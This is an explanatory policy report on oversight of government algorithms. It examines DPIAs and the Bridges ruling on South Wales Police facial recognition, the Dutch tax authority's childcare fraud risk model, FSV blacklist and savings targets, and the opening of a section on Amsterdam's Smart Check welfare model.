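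Delay also has different consequences. If OIRA spends four months reviewing a rule that protects factory workers, they go without that protection in the meantime. An agency waiting four months for a budget office to review an AI system that stops benefit payments can carry on with its existing process, which may be slow but is familiar. The delay would do more harm if the system were meant to find people missing out on benefits.

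Rules that pass OIRA review rarely come with a good plan for measuring their results, and budget checkpoints for AI would probably have the same weakness unless a government took care to avoid it. Of 108 rules that Report Card evaluators checked for such a plan, only one had a reasonably complete one. In 1978 President Carter forbade agency heads to approve a significant rule without a plan to evaluate it, but later presidents dropped the requirement. For an AI system, the plan could simply be for the agency to re-examine a random sample of the system's decisions every few months and report how many were wrong and whom they affected.

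Those reports would supply evidence of how much harm review prevents, which four decades of research on OIRA mostly lacks. The Report Card, the tax studies and the European boards' ratings all measure the quality of documents instead, and a well-argued analysis can accompany a harmful rule. A government setting up a new checkpoint for AI could test whether review works by fully reviewing a random sample of the systems below its threshold. If those systems later made fewer wrong decisions than the others below the threshold, the review would be the most likely reason.

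## Data protection impact assessments and police facial recognition in Wales

Unlike the presidential orders behind American regulatory review, the law on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in Britain and the European Union is enforceable in court. An organisation that has written a DPIA can usually go ahead without anyone else's approval, but someone whose data it uses can ask a judge to decide whether the assessment was adequate.

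Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after they twice used facial recognition cameras at places he was visiting. The police had written a data protection impact assessment for the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the assessment was inadequate and that the police had used the cameras unlawfully.

### What a DPIA must contain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a planned use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation that decides how to use the data, known as the controller, must carry out the assessment before that use begins. Agence Europe's *Few EU bodies have finalised a data protection impact assessment* gives profiling and large-scale surveillance of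 public places as examples of high-risk uses. The requirement doesn't depend on cost, so it covers cheap systems that a spending threshold would miss.

The controller itself decides whether a project is risky enough to need a DPIA. Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, report that privacy professionals look for warning signs such as biometric data (measurements of the body) or data about children, but still find the decision difficult.

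British police forces have a similar duty under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lists four things a DPIA must contain. The right-hand column gives examples of what each could mean for a facial recognition camera.

| Required content | Example for a police camera |
|---|---|
| A general description of the planned use of data | Whose faces the police are looking for, where the cameras go, how long the police keep images |
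| An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms | Officers stop the wrong person; the software makes more mistakes with some groups |
| The measures planned against those risks | Limits on who can be on the list; accuracy tests by race and sex |
| Safeguards, security and ways to show compliance with the law | Automatic deletion; a record of who looked at each match |

The GDPR also requires controllers to seek advice from their data protection officer, who monitors whether the organisation follows the law. The officer can object, but the controller makes the decision and is responsible for it.

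The law requires the controller to involve an outsider only if the DPIA finds a high risk that the planned measures don't reduce enough. The controller must then consult the data protection regulator before going ahead, as Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues explain in *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (2024). The regulator can ban a use of data, so this part of the law can work as an approval checkpoint. But the controller decides how much risk remains, so it can avoid the consultation by judging that risk to be low enough. New South Wales closed a similar loophole in its AI reviews in 2026.

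The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish their DPIAs, although Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends it.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped pay for them. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the system worked. Cameras on a police van or a pole filmed everyone who walked past. The software, NeoFace Watch, turned each face into a set of numbers and compared it with the faces on a watchlist. It gave each comparison a similarity score and alerted an officer if that score was above a set level. The officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person.

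If that level is too low, the software flags many innocent people, and if it is too high, the software misses people who are on the list.

The police used the cameras at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The system immediately deleted the facial data of anyone who didn't match a watchlist. The watchlists included escaped prisoners and missing people, but also "persons simply of possible interest" to the police for intelligence purposes.

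Bridges says he came within range of the cameras on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. On the shopping street, the police were looking for 919 people. One was suspected of a serious crime, 382 were wanted on warrants, and the other 536 were, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges saw no signs about the cameras until he was close to the van. He took the police to court with support from the civil liberties organisation Liberty.

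### Why the court found the DPIA inadequate

The police had put some thought into their DPIA. It explained how the cameras worked and stated that the police meant to process "as many individuals as possible". It acknowledged that people might find the cameras intrusive and that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, was relevant. It then listed the conditions for lawfully interfering with that right and concluded that the police would meet all of them.

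Bridges lost his first case in 2019. The court would have rejected a DPIA only if the controller's approach was "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". According to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, the police's documents "just about passed muster".

The Court of Appeal disagreed because the rules in South Wales didn't make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the police could put the cameras. Police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to limit what individual officers can do. The police had therefore breached Article 8. Since the DPIA assumed that they had not, it had failed to assess the resulting risks properly or to plan measures against them.

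The ruling on the DPIA is narrow. The Information Commissioner, who heads the regulator, had told the court that the DPIA did not adequately consider what happens to innocent people whom the software flags, or whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not decide these points because they fell outside the grounds of appeal, and it thought some of the other criticisms were unfair. A controller could therefore study every practical harm carefully and still fail the test because its lawyers misread the law. It is less clear from this case whether a court would reject a DPIA that got the law right but contained little about harm.

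The court also declined to add up small harms. Bridges had argued that using the cameras was disproportionate because they scanned so many people. The judges replied that the effect on him and others in his position was negligible, and that weighing the harm was "not a question of simple multiplication". That may be reasonable when the system deletes a face within moments. But a court that looks mainly at the effect on one claimant will find it hard to judge a system that slightly harms half a million people, while a well-written DPIA could cover the effect on all of them.

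### The police never tested for bias

The judgment's ruling on the public sector equality duty did more to change what the police had to find out. South Wales Police completed an equality assessment in April 2017, which raised no concerns, and never wrote another. The court said the duty is "not a question of ticking boxes". It held that the duty continues for as long as a public body uses a system, and that the body has to get any information it needs but lacks.

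Dominic Edgell, a police officer, checked the alerts from a year of deployments for bias. Of the 290 alerts, 208 were wrong. Among the people the software wrongly flagged, 98.5 per cent were "white north European", almost the same as the 98 per cent among correct matches. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

These figures leave out everyone who walked past the cameras without causing an alert. About 205 of the false alerts were for white north Europeans and 3 were for everyone else, but whether the software treated the two groups equally depends on how many of each were in the crowd.

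| People in the crowd who weren't white north Europeans | False alerts per 10,000 white north Europeans | False alerts per 10,000 other people |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 21 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 6 |

The same alerts could come from software that is biased against minorities or from software that makes fewer mistakes with them. The police couldn't tell which, because their system deleted the faces that didn't match. Deletion protects privacy, but it meant the police needed a separate test in which they knew who was in the crowd.

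The figures for men and women should have prompted such a test. About 66 per cent of the alerts for men were wrong, compared with 82 per cent of those for women. Edgell explained that many of the false alerts for women involved just two faces on the watchlist, whose features were so ordinary that the software matched them with many people. That may fully explain the difference, but it doesn't help a woman whom officers stop by mistake.

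The police also relied on the manufacturer, whose representative told the court that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on many ethnic groups. The company would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that the police could not hand over their own legal duty to a supplier. Public bodies therefore have a good reason to demand testing rights before they sign a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

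The Court of Appeal also rejected two other defences that agencies often use for AI. The police had argued that an officer checked every match, but the court pointed out that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The lower court had been more lenient because the police were still testing the cameras, but the Court of Appeal thought it was, if anything, more important to collect information about bias during testing. American federal policy, by contrast, exempts AI pilots from some safeguards.

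The court found that the police had never checked the software for bias. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, so the court did not find that it was.

### What the police did next

The Court of Appeal declared that the police had acted unlawfully. It awarded no damages and did not order the police to stop using the cameras, because both sides had agreed that a declaration was enough. According to Computer Weekly's *Police use of facial recognition found unlawful in court*, the police said they would not contest the ruling.

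South Wales Police paused their use of live facial recognition and then restarted it as a trial. Police Professional's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* reports that the earlier deployments had led to 61 arrests, for offences including robbery, violence and theft. The police resumed regular use in April 2023, more than two and a half years after the judgment.

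By then the police had the test they should have had at the start, an evaluation of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute. The laboratory found that the police could use the software with settings that create no risk of bias, according to ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). In its own announcement, in Carmarthenshire News Online's *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed*, the force made the broader claim that there was "no risk" of the technology breaching equality requirements through bias. But the laboratory's finding depends on the settings, so police who lowered the score needed for an alert, perhaps to catch more suspects, could no longer rely on it.

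A test of the software also can't show whether officers choose fairly whom to scan. South Wales officers can now photograph someone with a smartphone and search police databases for the face. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025, and that two of the children were under ten.

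Ethnic minorities made up about 65 of the 271 people scanned (24 per cent). If officers had scanned minorities in proportion to their share of the population (7 per cent), the number would have been about 19, or about 30 in proportion to their share of arrests (11 per cent). The gap is too large to be chance, but the figures don't show why it exists. For example, officers might scan people who can't prove who they are, and those people may differ from the population as a whole. South Wales Police acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" in these results and said a review was under way.

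Children are a separate concern. In 2018 the force's own rules for live facial recognition kept under-18s off most watchlists because the software was less accurate with young faces.

### What research shows about DPIAs

One court case can't show how well DPIAs usually work, and the research is limited. Iwaya and colleagues searched for studies of how organisations use privacy impact assessments, including DPIAs, in practice. They found 746 publications and kept 45, of which 30 contained original research. Twenty-eight of these used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and four used surveys (two used both).

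They then checked the quality of the original research. Only ten of the 28 qualitative studies clearly described how the researchers collected their data, and only five had adequate procedures for analysing it. Bamberger and Mulligan's work on American agencies was among those that fell short on both. The surveys were no better, since most sampled whoever was easy to reach and none reported margins of error.

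The best of the surveys, by Wright and Wadhwa, went to the data protection authorities of all 27 EU countries, and 17 replied. That is a good response rate, but the survey asked for opinions and took place before the GDPR applied.

The studies report that developers who carried out an assessment became more aware of privacy, had to justify the data they collected, and sometimes found problems early enough to fix them cheaply. Elsewhere, staff completed the assessment and "put [it] on a shelf", or wrote it after the important decisions had been made, as also happened with fraud systems at the Dutch tax authority. Some organisations assessed the risk to themselves but not to the public. Others wrote a good assessment but had nobody to ensure that colleagues followed its recommendations. Iwaya and colleagues count how many studies mention each problem, which doesn't show how common the problem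 is.

Zarrabi and colleagues held focus groups to find out whether the GDPR had made a difference, first in January 2018, four months before it applied, and again in November 2019. Sixteen privacy professionals attended in 2018. The 2019 groups had ten participants (six consultants, two data protection officers and two academics), some of whom had also attended in 2018.

The participants thought more people now understood why data protection matters, but the assessments hadn't become much easier. The hardest part was judging how likely a harm was. One data protection officer said they were still making "an educated guess", as they had been in 2018. Another had finished the compulsory staff training in ten minutes by clicking through it.

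These groups were small, and people who volunteer to spend a day discussing privacy are probably more committed to it than most. If even they have to guess how likely harm is, a busy project team is unlikely to do better. But differences between the two sets of groups may reflect who attended as well as the GDPR's effects.

The best look at actual DPIAs comes from the EU's own institutions. Their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, surveyed them in February 2020 about their use of DPIAs (EDPS, 2020). According to Lexgo's *Data protection impact assessments* (2020), 39 institutions replied and the regulator reviewed 17 finished DPIAs. Agence Europe reports that most institutions hadn't finished any, and that the finished ones ran from 5 to 55 pages. The low number might mean that most institutions do little risky work, or that they had failed to recognise the risks. The rules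 were also little more than a year old at the time.

The regulator repeated the survey in 2024. According to the EDPS summary, the report covers only administrative data, not the police and criminal justice work of bodies such as Europol. It therefore provides little information about the uses of data most similar to the use of cameras in Cardiff.

None of these studies measures how much harm DPIAs prevent. They cover people's opinions of the process or the documents themselves, just as research on American regulatory review was mostly about the quality of the analyses. A regulator could test the value of checking DPIAs by closely examining a random sample, then comparing later complaints about those projects with complaints about the rest. Testing the value of writing DPIAs is harder, because the law requires one for every high-risk project.

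### How often does a DPIA stop a project?

There are few figures on how often organisations consult a regulator before starting a risky project. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, a presentation by an official at the EU regulator (García Sánchez, 2024), lists the small number of such consultations as one reason for the second survey.

This could mean that organisations are reducing the risks so well that they have nothing left to discuss. But reporting a high remaining risk invites the regulator to delay or ban the project, so organisations have a reason to rate it lower. South Wales Police had concluded that their cameras met every legal condition, and an organisation that believes this has little reason to report a high remaining risk. The regulator would have to examine some of the DPIAs that organisations did not send it before it could tell which explanation is right.

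There also appears to be no published count of projects that a DPIA halted, and such a count would miss projects that staff redesigned or dropped while writing the assessment. Iwaya and colleagues note that researchers have no central register of assessments in which to look for such changes.

Data protection officers might know, since they should see projects early. EDPS (2024) reports on a 2023 survey about their role, with 69 responses covering 71 EU bodies. In its summary, the regulator says it found a high level of compliance with the officers' advice. That is encouraging, but the bodies were answering their own regulator. Compliance could also be high because officers have learned not to give advice that would stop a project.

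### Do standard forms help?

In 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, produced a standard template for DPIAs. In a European research project's survey before the GDPR, many EU member states had already said they wanted a method that was quick and easy to use, according to Zarrabi and colleagues.

A common form helps a small organisation consider questions it might not have thought of, and it makes DPIAs easier to compare, which is difficult when one is 5 pages long and another is 55. But the professionals in the later focus groups found their existing templates more useful for proving compliance than for protecting people's data. One consultant called the British regulator's templates "so basic they're just killing me".

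South Wales Police now use a template too. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2025) covers retrospective facial recognition, in which officers search for a face from an existing image. The two forces have published the 75-page document. According to the template, staff should start filling it in when a project begins. The published copy has a completion date, but the start date is blank, so readers can't check whether staff did this.

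A template would probably not have fixed the original DPIA in South Wales, because the police had already considered whether the cameras respected private life and got the answer wrong. A form can do more by asking for evidence that is hard to invent. A team can answer "Have you considered bias?" with a reassuring paragraph. But if the form asks for the false alert rate for men and for women, and the name of whoever measured it, a team that hasn't run the test has to leave a blank that a data protection officer, a journalist or a judge can easily notice.

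### Judges in their own cause

Critics object that a data protection impact assessment makes an organisation the judge of its own project. The police wanted the cameras, wrote the assessment and concluded that they were lawful. Hiring an outside consultant doesn't remove the problem, because consultants depend on their clients for more work, and some told researchers they are under pressure to please them. A data protection officer has more protection than a consultant but still works for the organisation. One data protection officer in the researchers' focus groups described having to protect both the organisation and the people whose data it holds. These duties conflict when a project is useful to the organisation but harmful to the public.

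Defenders reply that a DPIA creates a record and a legal duty that courts can enforce. The Bridges case partly supports this. The DPIA gave the judges a clear statement of what the police intended and why they thought it was lawful, which officials might otherwise have had to reconstruct years later. Robodebt's officials left a much less clear record. However, the judges found the main fault, the lack of limits on watchlists and locations, by examining the police's policies and the general law. Bridges would probably have won on that point without the DPIA. The equality duty, which is separate from data protection law, exposed the missing bias test.

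Enforcement through the courts is also slow. The police started using the cameras in May 2017 and may have scanned half a million faces before the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020. The case depended on a claimant who happened to notice the cameras and had the support of a campaign group. The court acknowledged that most people whose faces the cameras scanned probably didn't know, and people scored by an algorithm in a benefits office may have nothing as visible as a police van to alert them.

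A court can also enforce only some kinds of improvement. The equality duty governs how a public body reaches a decision. Once a body has rigorously studied the effects on different groups, it can decide how much weight to give them, although separate laws forbid discrimination. So a judge can make the police test their software, but will usually let them decide whether the cameras are worth having.

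Even so, one ruling can influence organisations that never go to court. The judges said they hoped every force planning to use facial recognition would do everything reasonable to make sure its software wasn't biased. Other forces are now adopting the cameras. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned their first live deployment for 25 November 2026, in Bath, with equipment and expertise borrowed from South Wales. A force that borrows its cameras may have nothing to buy, so a check on spending could miss the project. The data protection and equality duties still apply, and under the Bridges ruling each force has to satisfy itself about bias. It could use the laboratory's results for South Wales, but it would need to check that they hold for its own settings and the people in its area.

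The government has also decided that self-assessment and lawsuits are not enough to oversee police facial recognition. In November 2026 it announced new laws and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog could act before anyone brings a claim if it sees a force's DPIA before the force deploys the cameras.

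The Home Office was helping to pay for the South Wales trials, so without any new law it could have made its funding conditional on a published DPIA, clear limits on watchlists and an independent test for bias. The force would then have needed the laboratory's results before it scanned anyone's face, and the Home Office would have needed someone who could tell that Edgell's alert figures were no substitute for those results.

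## The Dutch tax authority's fraud systems

The Dutch tax authority assessed a blacklist of suspected fraudsters and correctly concluded that it broke privacy law, but kept using it for another 13 months. South Wales Police, by contrast, wrongly concluded from their assessment that their cameras were lawful.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of families, often everything they had received in a year. Two systems were involved, the FSV blacklist and a risk model that selected claims for staff to check.

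The Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) investigated twice. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) examined what ministers had known, but its remit left out blacklists and risk profiles. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) covered both systems and their funding.

### A model finished in a weekend

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, based on estimates of their income and childcare costs. Until 2011, the authority's Benefits department could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. The department wanted to catch mistakes before paying. On 12 April 2013, the consultancy Deloitte presented its approach to a model for identifying risky applications.

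Nine days later, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria had been claiming Dutch benefits fraudulently. Amid the uproar, managers decided to speed up work on the model. Staff developed it further, tested it and put it into use between 27 and 30 April. The team leader, Paul Veringmeier, testified that nobody had written a functional design or a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), though the law did not require a DPIA until 2018.

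Experienced staff suggested the warning signs, and the model weighed them together. The signs for rent benefit included whether the applicant was Dutch, how often the applicant had moved, and whether the rent was divisible by ten. Those for childcare allowance included income, single parenthood and the age of the applicant's citizen number. A number issued long after someone's birth suggests that the person immigrated, so the model could detect a migration background without having it as a direct input.

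The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found that the authority had never tested whether these signs predicted anything. The model was meant to find applications with mistakes, but staff also used it to look for fraud. A Deloitte manager testified that the firm had warned of the risks of a model without enough training.

The model also learned from earlier checks, which could reinforce a bias. Suppose 1,000 single parents and 1,000 couples apply, and 10 per cent of each group make a mistake. If staff check 300 of the single parents and 100 of the couples, they will find about 30 mistakes among the single parents and 10 among the couples. A model that learns from those 40 mistakes, without correcting for how many people staff checked in each group, will link mistakes more strongly with single parents and select even more of them for checks. Checking some claims at random would expose the problem,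 and the inquiry recommended that agencies always do some checks without risk scores.

An older rule, "high allowance, high risk", selected similar people by picking out anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The rule came from sales tax. Because the state covers most of the poorest parents' childcare costs, in practice the rule singled out people on low incomes. A 2010 proposal for scoring these cases gave an applicant 10 points for foreign nationality, or 30 for being Nigerian or Dominican, and subtracted 50 for having savings.

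### A list of suspicions

FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility) was a shared database where staff recorded confirmed fraud, suspected fraud and requests for information from other public bodies. It did not make predictions. The database held about 540,000 entries on more than 270,000 people, including hundreds of children, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), a fining decision by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Some entries contained medical details, nationality or criminal records.

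A neighbour's tip could stay on the list without anyone investigating it. When investigators cleared someone, staff often failed to record the result. About 4,500 employees had access, and some could see only that a person was on the list, not why. People stayed on it for almost five years on average. The tax authority didn't tell them they were on it, even when they formally asked what data it held about them.

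If a benefits claimant was on the list, staff could check all of the claimant's applications by hand or withhold a final decision. In at least 400 cases, they withheld the decision for more than a year. Sometimes staff stopped an allowance as soon as they added the claimant to the list, before any investigation. The authority also refused some people help with their debts because they were on the list.

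Benefits staff had entered only 9,084 people in FSV by the end of 2019. Most of the others were listed because of their taxes, so FSV harmed many people outside the childcare scandal and explains only part of that scandal.

### From a flag to a debt

A high risk score led an employee to ask for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, but did not create a debt by itself. If the employee found an error, the department often set the parent's allowance for the year at zero, a practice known as "all or nothing".

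Suppose a mother's childcare costs €20,000 a year and the state covers 90 per cent of it. She receives €18,000 and has to pay the other €2,000 herself, but she pays only €1,500. The total paid for childcare is therefore €19,500.

repayment based on the costs actually paid = 18,000 − 0.9 × 19,500 = 450

repayment under "all or nothing" = 18,000

If the authority suspected malice or gross negligence, it also refused her a personal payment plan. She then had to repay the full sum in 24 monthly instalments of €750, or risk losing her car or her home.

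Many families were harmed without the use of a risk score. A separate team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and Benefits stopped the allowances of their customers in groups. The official in charge described 80 per cent of these customers as "bad" and 20 per cent as "good", but he told the House of Representatives' 2020 inquiry that the percentages were assumptions. This approach harmed 232 families at one agency in Eindhoven. The total number of families harmed in the scandal is therefore a poor measure of how many the software harmed.

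### Fraud checks that had to pay for themselves

In 2010 a new coalition government planned to save €180 million a year by getting tougher on benefit fraud. The government's economic forecasters had multiplied the number of recorded cases by an average three months' benefit:

(29,180 + 27,000) × €3,200 ≈ €180 million

The count included suspected fraud and failures to report information. Officials at the social affairs ministry doubted the saving was achievable, but their minister, Henk Kamp, considered himself bound by the coalition agreement.

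Some of the money had to come from childcare allowance. In spring 2011 the tax authority estimated that it could recover €10 million a year, which was too little to reach the total. Under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry, officials raised the estimate to €25 million without any evidence.

Several witnesses told the 2020 inquiry that this target had little effect on childcare allowance. A separate agreement from 2013, also for €25 million a year, mattered more. Benefits drew up a "business case" with the finance ministry's budget inspectorate. It received the money for extra checks and had to recoup at least as much by paying out less in benefits. The social affairs and interior ministries provided the money and, according to the former Benefits director, Gerard Blankestijn, wanted to "actually see [it] returned."

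The department used the money to hire about 100 people, whose teams mainly handled claims that the risk model had flagged. The teams found little fraud but still had to pay for themselves, so they looked for incorrect applications instead.

By September 2018 the department was falling short of its target, so its managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on people with allowances above €20,000. Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible, explained that some claims in any group are wrong, and that a mistake in a large claim counted for more. The department borrowed staff who handled parents' objections to do some of these checks, then postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks, into the new year. The delay also helped the department's 2018 figures, because any wrongful recoveries it had to reverse would now count against 2019.

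The managers had wanted to drop the target for some time, but they needed permission from the ministries that were getting the money back. They thought they were more likely to get it if they met the target first.

An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner compared the arrangement to an official topping up his salary with the fines he imposes, and called it a form of "moral corruption". Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister when the arrangement began, said the business case would have been fine if nobody had treated it as a target. That is hard to accept because the department had to report its results to the ministries that funded it. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, told the inquiry that hard targets were unwise, although a committee he chaired had asked for business cases for new anti-fraud measures.

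Prevention also made the target harder to meet. In 2018 the authority pointed out that its measured savings fell as it stopped more wrong applications at the start. The employee insurance agency, UWV, had the same difficulty with a business case meant to bring in €43 million. Once it began to receive income data automatically, people could no longer misreport their earnings, so the agency had fewer cases where it could recover money.

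### Why a budget gate can favour the worse system

Similar pressure can affect a project before anyone approves it. Suppose a budget office compares two invented systems for checking benefits.

| | Careful system | Harsh system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly cost | €10 million | €5 million |
| Money recovered | €15 million | €30 million |
| Part that people did not owe | €1 million | €20 million |
| Gain in the business case | €5 million | €25 million |
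| Gain without the wrongful recoveries | €4 million | €5 million |

If the business case lists only the cost and the total recovered, the harsh system looks five times as good, but almost all of that advantage comes from its mistakes. The last row still leaves out the cost of handling objections and what happens to a family that has to find €18,000. Robodebt's projected savings of A$1.1 billion had the same flaw.

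The problem may not show up in the results after launch either. A parent who doesn't understand the demand or can't afford a lawyer may pay money she doesn't owe, and her payment then appears to confirm the forecast.

A government still needs to know whether its checks cost more than they recover, and some claims are fraudulent. Blankestijn said that part of the Dutch savings came from refusing applicants who did not live in the Netherlands and had no right to the benefits. A savings estimate becomes dangerous when it includes wrongful recoveries as gains, and more so when staff have to meet it. The Dutch record is stronger evidence of how a target affects staff than of how officials choose between systems, because it includes no rival proposal for a gentler model that was rejected because of its cost.

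The budget inspectorate could have asked for an estimate of how much money people would later win back, and for a review of a random sample of cases to find mistakes that nobody had challenged. It could also have funded the fraud checks without requiring the tax authority to recoup the money. But it was badly placed to object, because it belonged to the finance ministry, as the tax authority did, and in June 2013 had itself asked for more revenue from fighting fraud.

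Outsiders could not easily object either. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member complained that the business case had become public only after long pressure (*Stopzetten kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020).

The savings were a bad deal for the state as well. The business case was supposed to bring in €125 million between 2014 and 2018. According to Brenninkmeijer (2021), the government later decided to pay victims €30,000 each as a first step. Paying that amount to about 4,200 families would use up the full €125 million, and Leijten notes in an economics journal that the compensation bill has risen with every budget.

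### What the target does not explain

The "all or nothing" rule was in use months before anyone wrote the business case. In late 2012 Weekers planned to reclaim only the contributions that parents at one childcare agency had failed to pay. On 19 December the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, ruled that the authority had been right to set a parent's allowance at zero. Weekers then accepted advice to demand full repayment. The court kept to its position until October 2019.

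In late 2014, when benefits officials already had a target to meet, they proposed basing the allowance on what parents had actually paid, possibly with a fine. They would have had little reason to suggest this softer rule if they had kept the harsh one for the money.

The law was also strict. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory division recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it because the benefits office was supposed to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without one. The 2024 inquiry by the Tweede Kamer blames all three branches of government and criticises the members of parliament and journalists who kept demanding tougher action on fraud.

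The target probably made a harsh system worse by increasing the number of checks on poor families and delaying their objections. The "all or nothing" rule made the target much easier to reach. If every correction counted in full, the department could have reached €25 million with about 1,400 demands for €18,000, like the one in the example, instead of about 56,000 demands for €450. Removing the target would have reduced the pressure to find mistakes, but parents who made one would still have faced financial ruin.

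### The assessment that found the problem

FSV began as a replacement for a tool that one part of the tax authority had built for itself. By 2015 the authority had an estimated 1,555 such home-made applications, most of them probably too cheap for a budget office to notice. Nobody with knowledge of privacy law helped develop FSV.

| Date | What the tax authority did |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2013 | Started using FSV |
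| April 2018 | Ran a quick privacy scan, which found problems with security, storage periods and purpose |
| 6 November 2018 to 21 January 2019 | Carried out a DPIA |
| May 2019 | Cleaned up the list and cut access to about 1,000 employees |
| Early 2020 | Asked its data protection officer for advice on the DPIA |
| 27 February 2020 | Stopped using FSV |

The DPIA started five years late, but its findings were sound. It warned that staff were recording unreliable suspicions without checking the facts, that the list contained medical and criminal information, and that being on it had itself become a reason for suspicion. By January 2019 the authority had concluded internally that its use of FSV broke the GDPR.

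The tax authority should have asked its data protection officer for advice during the DPIA, but it waited more than a year, until journalists asked about FSV. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the officer could have warned the authority earlier if it had asked in time. But the managers already knew the list was unlawful, so a warning would have helped mainly by making the problem harder to ignore. Cutting access in May 2019 was an improvement, but about 1,000 people could still consult the list.

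The assessor had already found the main faults in FSV, so a better form or a more expert assessor would not have fixed it. Somebody needed the power to order the tax authority to switch the system off. The finance ministry could have done this by refusing to fund FSV until the authority had dealt with the findings. But it would have needed to see the DPIA, and it was also responsible for the tax authority.

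### The fines

On 25 November 2021 the data protection authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister for the unlawful use of childcare claimants' nationality. The FSV decision of 7 April 2022 added €3.7 million, a record according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022).

| Violation in FSV | Fine |
|---|---:|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
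| No clearly defined purpose | €750,000 |
| Wrong and outdated information | €750,000 |
| Poor security | €500,000 |
| Late consultation of the data protection officer | €450,000 |
| Keeping data too long | €250,000 |

The minister accepted the findings. The decision also describes staff instructions and messages that treated gifts to mosques as a sign of fraud, and did the same with large medical deductions by people whose surnames ended in "-ić".

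Fines like these probably could not have changed the authority's behaviour. The whole FSV fine was about 15 per cent of what Benefits was supposed to recover in a single year, and it came two years after the list was gone. It was also imposed on a minister, so taxpayers paid it.

The authority prepared a replacement process for handling fraud signals. This time it submitted the revised DPIA to its data protection officer for advice, and it planned to send it to the regulator next. On 22 March 2022, probably as part of this work, the finance ministry formally consulted the regulator about a method for assessing cases and deciding how to treat them. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied on 21 July with *Advies beoordelen en bepalen voorgestelde behandelwijze* (2022). The four-month wait was long for a project team but short compared with the six years that FSV ran.

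### A register and an audit

The government set up a public register of algorithms after the scandal. In 2024 a member of the Dutch lower house asked why it contained only 5 per cent of the government's AI systems. Someone who suspects that software has flagged them is therefore unlikely to find that software in the register.

In October 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, which examined the AI systems that government organisations had reported. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, including a third of those they considered high-risk. The assessments they had made ranged from privacy tests to methods of their own, because there was no government-wide standard. There appears to be no newer government-wide count.

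The missing third is more troubling, because the organisations had already recognised that those systems were risky. They rated most of the others as minimal risk, and some of those probably didn't need a long assessment. But the organisations supplied both the ratings and the list of systems themselves. The count would probably have included the childcare risk model if the authority had reported it, but it would probably have missed FSV, a database that made no predictions.

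An assessment doesn't show that a system is safe, either. FSV would have counted as assessed from January 2019, while the tax authority was still using it. A more useful audit would also cover what each assessment found and how the organisation responded.

The government told the Tweede Kamer that the EU's AI Act would require risk assessments for high-risk systems, and that organisations could use existing tools for the rest. By early 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer was examining how Customs and the police, which both have strong powers over individuals, use algorithms.

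## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, stopped after a pilot

Amsterdam's city government dropped a welfare fraud model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), about three months after trying it on real applicants, even though the manager of the trial wanted to continue. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, kept using its blacklist for 13 months after concluding that it was unlawful. Amsterdam had also assessed and tested its model more thoroughly than most governments do.

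Amsterdam also let outsiders examine the result. Reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its documents. Their main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the findings were essentially the same.

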